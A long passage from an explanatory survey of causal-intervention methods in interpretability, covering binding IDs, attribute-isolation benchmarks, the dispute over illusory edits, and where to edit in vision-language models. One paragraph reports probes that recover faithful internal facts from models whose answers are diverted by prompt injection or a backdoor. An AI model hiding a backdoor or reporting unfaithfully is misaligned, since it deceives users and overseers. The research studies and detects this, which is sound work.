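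The predictions were better than chance, but not by much. On a correlation measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.24. A probe of the kind that Li, Nye and Andreas had used on the beaker stories scored 0.18, and a model trained directly on examples of GPT-J's failures scored 0.93. (On F1, another common measure, REMEDI scored 0.42, but the same method applied to an untrained network scored 0.51, so F1 is a poor guide here.)

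So the vectors that changed GPT-J's preference 98% of the time were weak at detecting what it already represented. This is possible because later layers can respond to a direction that the model doesn't normally use to store the information, and a probe along that direction would detect the information poorly. As with model E above, GPT-J may respond to REMEDI's vectors but rarely produce similar ones itself.

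### Changing the value or changing its owner

When a text describes two people, the model also has to represent which fact belongs to whom. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied this with two-sentence texts that place, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, followed by a question about which city one of the two lives in. They proposed that the model adds matching tags, which they call *binding IDs*, to the activations for each person's name and country. In their account, the model answers a question about Bob by finding the country whose tag matches his.

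This hypothesis predicts that an experimenter can change a value without changing its owner. Suppose another text begins "Carol lives in the capital city of Italy." The experimenter saves the activations for "Italy" at every layer and pastes them over those for "France." Both countries come first in their texts, so "Italy" carries the same tag that "France" did. A question about Alice should now get the answer "Rome," and one about Bob should still get "Bangkok." Feng and Steinhardt call this property *factorizability*.

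They tested it on the language model LLaMA-30b using 100 texts, and the probabilities shifted as predicted. When they replaced both a name and its country, questions about the new name led to the new country's capital. For questions about the old name, the model gave the candidate cities roughly equal probabilities, even though the sentence about that person was still in the input.

Replacing the activations for "France" at every layer is close to changing the word in the text, except that Feng and Steinhardt froze the activations for the other names and countries. Changing the word would also have changed any copies of it in the activations for "Bob" or "Thailand." Freezing those activations preserved any such copies, and the model could have used them to answer "Paris." Because the answer followed the edit, any copies must have had little effect.

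The second prediction, *position independence*, is that the model should match tags regardless of where the names and countries appear. Feng and Steinhardt tested this by editing the model's position information for each token, so that Alice's activations gradually moved to Bob's position and his to hers. The answers barely changed. Doing the same with the countries slightly raised the probability of whichever country came later, regardless of whom it belonged to. Swapping the two sentences in the text would be a weaker test, because the model would assign new tags as it processed them.

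### Swapping only the tags

Feng and Steinhardt also proposed that the tag is a vector that the model simply adds to the rest of the representation, so that

activation for "France" = vector for France + vector for the first pair.

If this is right, averaging over many texts should isolate the tag. The researchers subtracted the average activation for countries in the first pair from the average for countries in the second pair. They added this difference to the activation for "France" and subtracted it from the activation for "Thailand," which should swap the tags without changing the countries. The table shows the hypothesis's predictions.

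| Edit | Where does Alice live? | Where does Bob live? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Paris | Bangkok |
| Replace France with Italy | Rome | Bangkok |
| Swap the countries' tags | Bangkok | Paris |
| Swap the names' tags | Bangkok | Paris |
| Swap both sets of tags | Paris | Bangkok |

Without an edit, the model's answers agreed with the text on 99% of questions about the first person and 100% of questions about the second. Swapping the countries' tags reduced these scores to 0% and 3%, and swapping the names' tags reduced them to 0% and 1%. The scoring compared only the two candidate answers, so a model confused by the edit would have scored around 50%. Scores near zero mean that the model almost always gave the other person's city.

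Swapping both sets of tags brought agreement back to 97% and 99%. This is strong evidence that the edits don't work by disrupting the model, since two disruptions should do more harm than one. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The answers also show whether an edit changed a value or its owner. The edit changed a value if the answers now put Alice in Rome and leave Bob in Bangkok, and it changed the owners if the two trade cities. This distinction can't be seen in a rewritten text, because "Alice lives in the capital city of Thailand, and Bob lives in the capital city of France" could describe either a swap of countries or a swap of owners. The edited words name countries while the answers name cities, so the model still has to work out each capital after the edit.

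Tags from one kind of text often work in another. In a version with three people, Feng and Steinhardt removed the tags, which reduced accuracy to about chance, and then added tags taken from the same task or from other tasks. Tags from the same task gave an accuracy of 88%, tags from a task about colored shapes gave 71%, and tags from longer biographies gave 47%, compared with 31% for random vectors. Tag edits also had more reliable effects in larger models. However, Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task in which the model uses a different mechanism instead of binding IDs. Later studies looked for similar tags in models that process images.

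### A direction for order

Feng and Steinhardt did not determine what distinguishes one tag from another. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) proposed that tags differ by the order of the entities, that is, whether an entity came first, second or third in the list. This is compatible with position independence if the model records the order while processing the text and doesn't use the positions again.

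Dai and colleagues used texts that list seven boxes and their contents. One text puts coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and ends with "Box Z contains the." They collected the activations for the box's letter in the final phrase and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the boxes lined up along one direction in the order the text listed them.

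Dai and colleagues then moved the activation for the first box along this direction in equal steps. After one step, the model completed "Box Z contains the" with "stone," and after two steps with "map." In their three published examples, 15 of the 18 answers match the number of steps, and the other three repeat or skip an item. They explain that each place in the list covers a range of values, so a fixed-size step can stay within a range or jump over one.

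This edit changes the question's mention of the box, whereas Feng and Steinhardt edited the activations for the description. "Stone" is also the correct answer to a question about Box M, so the model may be answering about Box M instead, with no change in how it represents what each box holds. Reports that follow this kind of edit show how the model finds an answer, but give less evidence about how it represents the facts.

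### Where position stops working

Most of this evidence comes from short lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of up to 20 groups, such as a person and a food they love. It compared three ways a model might find the answer to "What does Tim love?" The model could look up Tim's place in the list (a *positional* mechanism), look up the name "Tim" (a *lexical* mechanism), or follow a pointer straight to the answer, "tea," in the text (a *reflexive* mechanism).

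Some questions require the reflexive mechanism. These models process text from left to right, so in "Tim loves tea," the activation for "Tim" can't contain anything about tea. The model therefore can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name whose activation contains information about tea.

An interchange intervention can distinguish the mechanisms if each would produce a different answer. In one example, the base text pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and the question is what Tim loves. The source text pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the final-token activation from the source run into the base run, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer.

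| What the pasted activation carries | Where it leads in the base text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A place in the list (second) | Joe | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | Ann | ale |
| A pointer to the source's answer (pie) | Pete | pie |
| Nothing the model uses | Tim | tea |

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it explained only about 20% of the answers from Gemma-2-2b, the smallest model. Some of the remaining answers matched the lexical or reflexive mechanism. Others named items near the position that the positional mechanism predicted, which suggests that the model represented position only roughly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined all three mechanisms in one model, and the combined model's predicted probabilities had 95% agreement with those of the language models.

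"Pie" is also the source's answer, so the activation might already contain the finished answer instead of a pointer to it, as with the late swaps in Qwen2-VL-7B above. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a separate experiment to address this difficulty.

These results make a failed edit harder to interpret. Feng and Steinhardt's near-perfect swaps used two pairs, where position works well. If someone edits only the position code for the tenth of 20 people and the answer doesn't change as predicted, the model may still represent who loves what. Like model D, it may reach the answer by a second route, in this case the name.

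### When models develop binding IDs

Li and Webb (2026) trained small models from scratch to find out what leads a model to use binding IDs (*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*). In one task, the model is given two entities, each followed by its attribute, and then one of the entities again. For example, after "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" the model should predict "tall." In training, the researchers used arbitrary tokens as the words and paired them afresh in each sequence.

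Li and Webb estimated the two tags from half the entities and tested them on the other half. At the final token, they subtracted the tag for one pair and added the tag for the other. They counted a flip if the model then gave the other entity's attribute. Because they estimated the tags without the test entities, a flip can't come from a direction tied to particular names.

With varied training data, the edit flipped 100% of the answers. The rate fell to 44% when each token appeared only as an entity or only as an attribute during training, and to 23% when the vocabulary had five tokens. A network with no attention mechanism also reached 100%, so binding IDs don't depend on the transformer's design.

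Li and Webb found a related pattern in a task where models had to continue an abstract sequence such as A B A. With 100 tokens and two rules, models reached 95% accuracy on new examples, but editing their representation of the rule flipped only 5% of their answers. Much later in training, the flip rate rose sharply while accuracy stayed high, so the edit revealed a change that an ordinary accuracy test would have missed. In other versions of the task, changing the input also exposed shortcuts. Models that relied on the roles tokens had played in training failed when Li and Webb reversed those roles.

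The models in these experiments were about the size of the smallest GPT-2. The edit also acts on the question's mention of the entity, so it has the same limitation as the edit along the order direction.

### Changing one attribute and leaving the others

An edit can change the answer about the intended person but also change other facts about that person. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that measures this. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. The facts come from the model's training instead of from the text, but the same questions arise.

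For example, a method might identify a part of Llama2-7B's activation for "Paris" as encoding the continent. The researchers score the method on two tests. In the first, they run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replace that part with its value from "Tokyo is a large city," which should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia." In the second, they make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak," where the answer should still be "French."

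- **Cause** is the share of swaps after which the answer about the chosen attribute takes the source entity's value.
- **Iso**, short for isolation, is the share of swaps after which answers about the entity's other attributes stay correct, averaged over those attributes.

The overall score is the average of the two. Huang and colleagues tested each method on entities that were not in its training data and, separately, on new wordings.

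| Method | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Distributed alignment search | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task distributed alignment search | 60.1% | 65.6% |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to split activations into many features without being told what to look for. Distributed alignment search learns directions whose replacement changes the chosen answer. Huang and colleagues introduced a multi-task version that also rewards directions that leave the other answers unchanged. Because both versions learn from the answers, they are part of a later dispute over directions that change an answer but that the model doesn't normally use.

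If the model answers every unedited question correctly, an edit that does nothing scores about 0% on Cause and 100% on Iso, for an average of about 50%. An edit that changes everything about the entity also averages about 50%, with the two scores reversed. Compared with that 50%, even the best method's average of 60.1% is modest, and the separate scores are more informative than their average. For example, the multi-task method's isolation score for the country attribute rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so the attributes become easier to separate in later layers.

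All five methods that used labelled data had trouble separating some pairs of attributes. Changing a city's country tended to change its language, and changing its latitude tended to change its longitude. The benchmark counts both as failures of isolation, but the second seems worse. If Paris were in Japan, its residents would probably speak Japanese, so a change in language may show that the model is using the edited country, as with Euler's move to Venice. A new latitude doesn't imply a new longitude, so that change suggests that the edit altered more than it should have. Iso therefore works best with attributes that don't follow from the one being edited.

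### Correct readouts and wrong answers

Binding also makes it possible to read whole facts from a model's activations. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, decoded statements such as "Greg works as a nurse" and "Laura works as a physicist." *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the steps for a similar example about where people live. One probe finds names, another finds countries, and a binding probe matches each name to its country using a part of the activation where words that belong together have similar values.

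Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences, with a fixed list of possible facts. The probes still worked when the researchers rewrote the texts as short stories or translated them into Spanish.

They then tested three situations in which a model's answers contradict the text. In one, the text contains a *prompt injection*, an instruction meant to divert the model from its task. In another, the model has a *backdoor*, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off. The third involves gender bias. In all three, the decoded facts still matched the text. Feng and colleagues conclude that language models often represent a text faithfully but report it unfaithfully.

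*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) applies another method of reading bindings to the gender-bias case. In its example text, a nurse lives in Singapore, a CEO lives in Canada, and the person living in Canada is female. The model should therefore link the CEO with "female," although the stereotype is male. This method, too, could recover such bindings from the model's activations.

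Such readouts have limits, especially when a text describes changes. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) probed Llama-3.1-70B after it had read about objects in several boxes and operations on them, and found that the final token did not consistently encode the contents of all the boxes. A probe there would miss much of the situation, even if the model could answer a question about any one box. The propositional probes avoid this problem by reading each name and attribute at its own token.

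These errors seem to arise at a different point from those studied with REMEDI. When GPT-J called Anita a nurse, the information about her law office had probably not reached the representation of her name in a usable form. In the cases Feng and colleagues studied, the model's activations contained the right fact, but its answer didn't match. Editing could help explain why. Suppose a model reads about a female CEO and a male nurse but still calls the CEO "he." An experimenter could swap the bindings so that the model represents the CEO as male and the nurse as female, then ask about both. If neither answer changes, the model is probably answering from the stereotype or from another copy of the information. If the probabilities shift toward the edited binding, the model does use that representation, but something else outweighs it.

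## The dispute over what a successful edit proves, from 2023

An edit succeeds when the model gives the answer that matches the edit. The experiments above treat success as evidence that the model normally uses the edited representation. Since 2023, several groups have shown how an edit can succeed even when the model doesn't normally use that representation. The problem is worst for methods such as REMEDI and distributed alignment search, which learn where to edit by searching for whatever changes the answer. Such a search can select any edit that works, whether or not it acts through the model's usual computation.

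### A pathway that opens only during the edit

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a minimal example. A network takes a number x, computes three hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2·h₂ + h₃. The output always equals x, and it depends on x only through h₃. The value h₁ is *disconnected*, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The value h₂ is *dormant*, because it is 0 for every input but would affect the output if it changed.

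Suppose a researcher patches along the direction **v** = (1, 1, 0)/√2, an equal mix of h₁ and h₂. The researcher measures how far the base and source activations lie along **v**, then moves the base along **v** by the difference. With x = 1 as the base and x′ = 5 as the source, the measurements are 1/√2 and 5/√2, so the patch adds (4/√2)·**v** = (2, 2, 0) to the base activation.

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
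|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source, x′ = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch h₁ alone | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch h₂ alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch h₃ alone | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch along **v** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

For any two inputs, the patched values are ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x), and the output is (x′ − x) + x = x′. The patch along **v** therefore works as well as the patch to h₃, although neither h₁ nor h₂ carries x to the output in normal use. The patch along **v** changes h₂ in proportion to the difference between the two inputs' h₁ values.

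The same thing could happen with the red cube. The model's activations might differ along one direction between pictures of red and blue cubes without any later layer using that difference. Moving the activations along a second direction might make "blue" a more likely answer, even though they never vary along it on real pictures. A patch along the sum of the two directions would then change the answer to "blue."

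Makelov and colleagues found a case of this in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary." Earlier research had found that the model represents which name came first, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this. Distributed alignment search still found a direction in that MLP along which an edit shifted the model toward the wrong name. The MLP has many disconnected directions because its last step compresses 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on the result.

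The table compares several patches taken from a sentence with the names in the other order. The first measure is how much each patch reduces the model's log-odds preference for the correct name. A 100% reduction means the model has no preference on average.

| What the patch replaces | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer 8 MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
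| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP, which inserts a state the layer does reach on the other sentence, slightly strengthened the right answer. The learned MLP direction worked mostly through its disconnected part, whereas the residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in the corresponding test. The researchers could find an effective MLP direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the existence of such a direction shows very little about what the MLP learned.

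They recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers compute at a token position has to pass through it. They also recommend checking how later components use the direction, rather than relying only on the final answer.

### A test that good directions can fail

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that removing the disconnected part can make a good direction look bad. In the toy network, h₃ is clearly the right place to edit. But the direction (0, 0, 1) also has a disconnected part, because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this direction from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8, only 20% of the full change.

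The 20% figure depends on leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2) unscaled. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and this one is shorter. Scaling it up to length 1 gives 5, the full change. However, the test still can't distinguish it from the misleading direction **v**, which also passes. Without its disconnected part, **v** keeps 40% of its effect if left unscaled and all of it if scaled to length 1. The toy network's output depends on only one combination of the hidden values, so removing the disconnected part makes the two directions the same. The test should be more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output depends on 768 combinations.

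Wu and colleagues also argued more generally that the activations real inputs produce will usually vary along some disconnected directions, so a faithful direction may well include a disconnected part. They interpreted the 4.2% flip rate as a failure to find any relevant structure in the MLP. In their own replication, they got about 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream.

Makelov and colleagues had preferred the log-odds measure because several components often contribute to one answer. If three components each shift the preference by half, together they reverse it, although none would flip many answers alone. Wu and colleagues replied that this measure can make a trivial change look large. If the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the measure shows a reduction of about 50%. It seems best to report both measures along with the original probabilities.

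The two groups also disagree about whether "illusion" is the right word. Rotating the toy network's hidden values makes **v** look like the normal route and h₃ look like part of a strange one. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a similar rotation in a real transformer would have to mix components that have different functions. The MLP might also contain two signals about the names that normally cancel, and the edit might separate them. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely to be common, since similar directions appear with random weights.

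The evidence from GPT-2 supports applying their practical advice to experiments on reports. If a learned direction changes the answer but the natural activation of the whole component doesn't, a researcher should not conclude that the model uses that direction when it answers from the input.

### Activations that no input produces

The patched state (3, 2, 1) in the toy network is also impossible to produce from any input, because h₁ and h₃ are always equal and h₂ is always 0. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) studied how often patching produces such states in practice and whether it matters.

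Grant and colleagues call an edited activation *divergent* if it lies outside the range of activations that real inputs of the intended kind produce. Even a simple swap of coordinates between two real activations can cause this. Suppose the activations for blue cubes fill a disc of radius r, with one activation at the right edge and another at the top. Combining the horizontal position of the first with the vertical position of the second gives an activation at a distance of r√2 from the center, outside the disc. They proved that for any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates, some swaps produce activations outside the shape.

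They also found divergence with three common methods, including in a replication of Feng and Steinhardt's edits to binding tags. They stress that this doesn't make the original conclusions wrong. A claim about the final answer isn't affected by a change along a direction that later layers ignore, or by a change in the size of a value if later layers use only its sign. The same changes might matter for a claim about what happens inside one of those layers.

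Their example of misleading divergence is a small network with three units that can only be positive or zero. The network outputs class A if the units sum to more than zero and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. The researchers made a steering vector that points from B to A and added it to each B activation.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
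| First natural A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second natural A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either natural B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, edited toward A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, edited toward A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the output to A, but the first does so entirely through unit 3, which is zero for every natural activation. Someone who checked only the output would count both edits as successes, although only the second works through a unit that natural A inputs use.

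One control is to move the edited activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations and see whether the effect persists. In the example, the first edit's effect disappears, which reveals the problem with that edit. But the second edit's effect disappears too, because the control moves both edited activations to the average of the two A activations, which the network puts in class B. Checking which units become active is more informative here because it distinguishes the two edits.

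Divergence can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the edited activation produces class A until a separate context signal rises above 0.75, and then it produces a third class, C. Without the edit, a signal below 1 never produces C. An experimenter who tried only low values of the signal would miss this. For an edit to a cube's color, the other contexts include other questions about the same picture, so control queries help detect these effects too.

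Grant and colleagues then tried to reduce divergence. They added a term to distributed alignment search that penalizes edited activations for differing from natural ones with the same feature values. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering the edits' success rate. On artificial data, a version of the penalty reduced a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99%. Directions learned this way also worked better on classes left out of training.

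An edit that causes less divergence may still use unusual pathways, and Grant and colleagues have no general method for identifying the harmful cases. Divergence also isn't always a flaw in an experiment, because the edits to unreachable Othello boards depended on it.

### A search that can fit almost anything

Distributed alignment search rotates an activation before replacing part of it. The rotation is an *alignment map*, a reversible function that is supposed to separate the feature from everything else. A rotation can only isolate features that lie along straight directions, so a researcher might also want to allow curved maps.

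In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if there is no limit on the map, then for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some map makes every swap agree with the algorithm. The proof's main assumptions are that different inputs always give different activations, and that at every layer some activation leads to each possible output.

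Roughly, if each activation identifies its input, a flexible enough map can recover the two inputs and compute the algorithm's answer after the swap. It can then output an activation that makes the network give that answer. Because the map itself computes the answer, perfect agreement shows nothing about how the network solves the task.

Their experiments show that researchers can find such maps in practice. They used a task like the one with Mary and John, and models from the Pythia family with 31 to 410 million parameters. They tested the hypothesis that a model detects the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. With a curved map, agreement reached 100% in models with random weights, which can't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but a curved map with eight layers gave nearly perfect agreement at every step. With linear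 maps, agreement followed a trend similar to the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

The choice of map also affects conclusions about where a network stores something. In a smaller network that judged whether pairs of vectors were equal, linear maps worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones. With curved maps, the difference between layers disappeared. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related theoretical point that even if two systems agree under all the corresponding interventions, this may not show which part of the network represents which variable.

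The theorem shows only that a map exists, not that a researcher can learn one from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. But the experiments measured agreement on pairs kept out of training, so testing on held-out pairs is not enough. A better control is to run the same search on a copy of the model with random weights. If the search succeeds there too, its success on the trained model is weak evidence.

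Restricting the search to linear maps also helps, but it assumes that the model encodes the feature linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. This supports linear maps as a default, but it is hard to know how strongly, because most searches have used linear tools.

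*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear maps can mislead as well. In its thought experiment, a language model correctly follows "the key" with "is" and "the keys" with "are." The researchers add a neuron that is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. The neuron has no connections to anything later, so the model behaves exactly as before. But suppose they patch along a direction halfway between this neuron and the model's singular–plural direction. Patching from a sentence about a woman into one about a man can then change "is" to "are," which makes gender seem to control the verb.

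This resembles the toy network above, except that the singular–plural direction is active in normal use, so a check for dormant directions won't flag it. In a real model, the gender direction might also affect other outputs, and then removing the disconnected part wouldn't expose the problem either. Sutter and colleagues report finding such combinations in trained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using maps only slightly more general than rotations.

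Their thought experiment suggests another control, testing a hypothesis known to be false. If the same method can make a ball's size appear to control the reported color of a cube, its success with the cube's own color means little. Methods that don't search for a change in the answer, such as subtracting one average activation from another, are much less prone to this problem, but they can still produce divergent activations, as in the example with three units.

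### Tokens that sway a count without containing it

Even an edit that acts through the model's normal processing can mislead researchers about what the edited activation encodes. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer trained to count black squares and rectangles in simple images. It was right on every test image. The model processes one token per image patch, plus a summary token, CLS, from which it produces the count.

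Huang and Chang compared an image of two objects, A and B, with the same image after removing B. They copied the activation for object A from the first image into the second. Object A is identical in both images, so this shouldn't add an object. But copying the activation in the middle layers changed the model's count from 1 to 2, and copying in the reverse direction changed it from 2 to 1.

Other evidence suggests that A's token does not contain the total count. Linear probes could read the count only poorly from object tokens in these layers. In larger examples, the swap also raised the count without transferring the source's total. When the source had three objects and the base only one, copying the shared object's activation raised the count to 2, never to 3. With four objects in the source, copying one token also gave 2, copying two gave 3 at some layers, and copying three never gave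 4.

In the last layers, probes could read the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those tokens no longer changed the answer. Probe accuracy on the CLS token passed 90% by the middle layers, yet swapping that token changed the answer only in the final ones. Huang and Chang suggest that attention first moves information from the object tokens to CLS and then stops using the object tokens, but they call this explanation preliminary.

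These results show why the two-object experiment was too easy. Any upward push from 1 was likely to land on 2, which was also the source's count. With three or four objects, a push and a real transfer would produce different answers. Experiments on color or position should likewise use values for which a vague shift toward the source wouldn't produce the edit-consistent answer. Probing the edited location also helps test whether the activation contains the specific value the experimenter claims to have changed.

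### Pushing the word "blue"

When a model's report follows an edit, the simplest alternative explanation is that the edit made the answer word more likely without changing the represented feature. The experiment with Qwen2-VL-7B showed that swaps at the final token of a question can do this. Edits along learned directions may do it too, because the search for a direction favors any that produces the word.

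In an experiment on GPT2-XL, Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. Wu and colleagues pointed out that such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, and many directions could probably do that. Learning one direction from many facts and testing it on others would give better evidence that it represents location.

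Sometimes the two explanations are hard to separate from the output alone. In their paper on world models, Li and colleagues discuss a network trained to continue Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracks whether a review is positive or negative, and setting that neuron's value makes the continuation positive or negative. They treat the neuron as a simple model of the reviewer's feelings. But it could instead encode the tone of the words the network is about to write, and the edit would change the continuation's tone in either case.

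Reports make this easier to test, because an experimenter can ask different questions about the same edited feature. Suppose a picture shows a red cube, a green ball and a blue cylinder, and the edit is meant to turn only the cube blue. The table shows what to expect if the edit works, if it strongly promotes the word "blue," or if it makes the model treat every object as blue.

| Question | No edit | Only the cube becomes blue | The word "blue" becomes likely | Every object becomes blue |
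|---|---|---|---|---|
| What color is the cube? | red | blue | blue | blue |
| What color is the ball? | green | green | blue | blue |
| Is the cube red? | yes | no | yes | no |
| Is the cube the same color as the ball? | no | no | no | yes |
| Is the cube the same color as the cylinder? | no | yes | no | yes |

The first question can't distinguish between these explanations. The second and fourth are controls. The third and fifth are about consequences of the edit, and their answers should change in opposite directions, so a general tendency to say "yes" or "no" wouldn't explain the result. For a fair test, the experimenter should finalize the edit before asking these questions, because a direction trained on all five could just encode their answers.

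The new legal moves in Othello and the answer "Rome" in Feng and Steinhardt's test were consequences of this kind, and they are much harder to explain as the edit pushing the model toward one word. But association can still produce some consequences. Euler's move to Venice, for example, may reflect only the model's association of opera with Italy. A comparison between two objects in a picture is a stronger test because the right answer depends on both objects.

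An edit that changes one answer but not related ones is also hard to interpret. Makelov and colleagues cite studies in which editing one fact in a model's weights often failed to change related facts. The edit may have changed only the wording of one answer, or the model may be bad at drawing the inference. To tell these apart, an experimenter can give the model the changed fact as ordinary input, by showing it a picture with a blue cube or stating the fact in the text. If the model answers the related question correctly with that input but not after the edit, the edit probably missed something the model normally uses.

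### When the answer doesn't change

An edit can succeed too easily, but it can also fail even though the model uses the representation, for example because a second copy or a backup component supplies the answer, as described above.

Later layers may also restore the original value, which is why the edits to Othello-GPT had to cover several layers. This may also have happened with the CLS token in the counting model. The count was readable from that token in the middle layers, but attention may still have been writing new information to it, so an early swap wouldn't last.

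The model may also spread the information over several components. When Wu and colleagues looked for the order of the names in GPT-2's layer 8, they first searched each attention head separately and flipped 0% of the answers. When they searched the output of the whole attention layer, they flipped about 48%. The failure on single heads therefore didn't show that this layer's attention lacks the information.

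The 0% also depends on how the edits were scored. Counting only flipped answers misses any effect too small to reverse the answer, as with model B above. A null result is therefore more convincing if the probabilities barely change. It is also more convincing if a probe confirms that the edit is still present in later layers, and if the same method can change answers about some other feature. Controls that vary the timing of an edit or clamp other activations can further narrow the possible explanations.

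The most direct way to deal with backup copies of a representation is to edit all the known ones together. But a larger edit is more likely to produce activations unlike any that occur naturally. And if the model's report still doesn't change, the researcher has ruled out only the copies they knew about.

| Objection | Control | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The edit opens a dormant pathway | Edit the residual stream; remove the disconnected part of the direction; compare with patching the whole component | Faithful directions can also have a disconnected part, and some misleading ones use only active directions |
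| The edited activation is unlike any natural one | Measure the difference; check which units become active; repeat the edit in several contexts | Which differences matter, and what happens in contexts nobody tested |
| The search can fit almost any hypothesis | Use linear maps; repeat the search on a model with random weights and on a false hypothesis | Whether the model encodes the feature linearly, and whether the map has joined two unrelated directions |
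| The activation sways the answer without encoding the value | Probe the edited location; choose values for which a mere shift gives the wrong answer | What the activation does encode |
| The edit promotes the answer word | Ask several questions with different answers, including consequences and control queries | Association can produce some consequences, and weak reasoning can hide others |
| The edit fails because another copy takes over | Edit known copies together and at several layers; measure probabilities; show that the method works on another feature | There may be unknown copies, and larger edits are less natural |

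## Editing color and position inside vision-language models, from 2025

In a text, an experimenter can change what a model represents about a country by editing the activations for one word. But a red cube in a picture usually covers several patches, so several visual tokens carry parts of it, and words in the question, such as "cube," may also take in information from the picture. Much of the work on vision-language models since 2025 has therefore gone into finding where to edit. Most of these experiments edit an object's position rather than its color, because the models use position to find the object a question is about.

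### Where to edit

Attention moves information between tokens using three vectors, a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. A token compares its query with the keys of earlier tokens, and the better the match, the more of the earlier token's value it adds to its own activation. Keys therefore determine which tokens the model reads from, while the values hold the information it reads. Editing only the keys can make the model read from a different object without changing how it encodes either object's color.

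| Place of the edit | What the edit can change | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder's output | Everything the language model receives from the chosen patches | Some models feed in more of the picture at later layers |
| Visual tokens inside the language model | What later layers can read from those patches | The model may already have copied the information elsewhere |
| Attention keys of visual tokens | Which patches the model reads from | The colors themselves stay the same |
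| Words in the question | What the model has linked to "cube" or "red" | The information may be on a different word from the expected one |
| Final token before the answer | What the model has gathered for its answer | In late layers, this is the answer itself |

### What three possible answers reveal

The main problem with a swap at the final token is telling what it transferred. Cui and colleagues solved this in the experiment with three colored squares described above by choosing pictures and questions so that each possibility would produce a different answer. Suppose the base picture shows red, green and blue squares from left to right, and the question asks for the color of the square to the left of the green one. The source picture shows brown, gray and black squares, and its question asks for the color of the square to the right of the gray one.

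| Answer after the swap | What the swap transferred | Layers in Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Nothing the model uses | 0 to 19 |
| Blue | The place of the requested square | 20 to 22 |
| Black | The color of the requested square | 23 to 27 |

"Blue" is the most informative answer because it is wrong for both original runs. The source picture contains no blue square, and the blue square isn't the correct answer to the base question. The model must have combined a position from the source with a color from the base picture. If both pictures had used the same colors in the same order, "blue" could have resulted from transferring either the position or the color.

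The lack of any effect up to layer 19 means only that the final token doesn't yet hold information about the squares that affects the answer. The model may already represent where they are.

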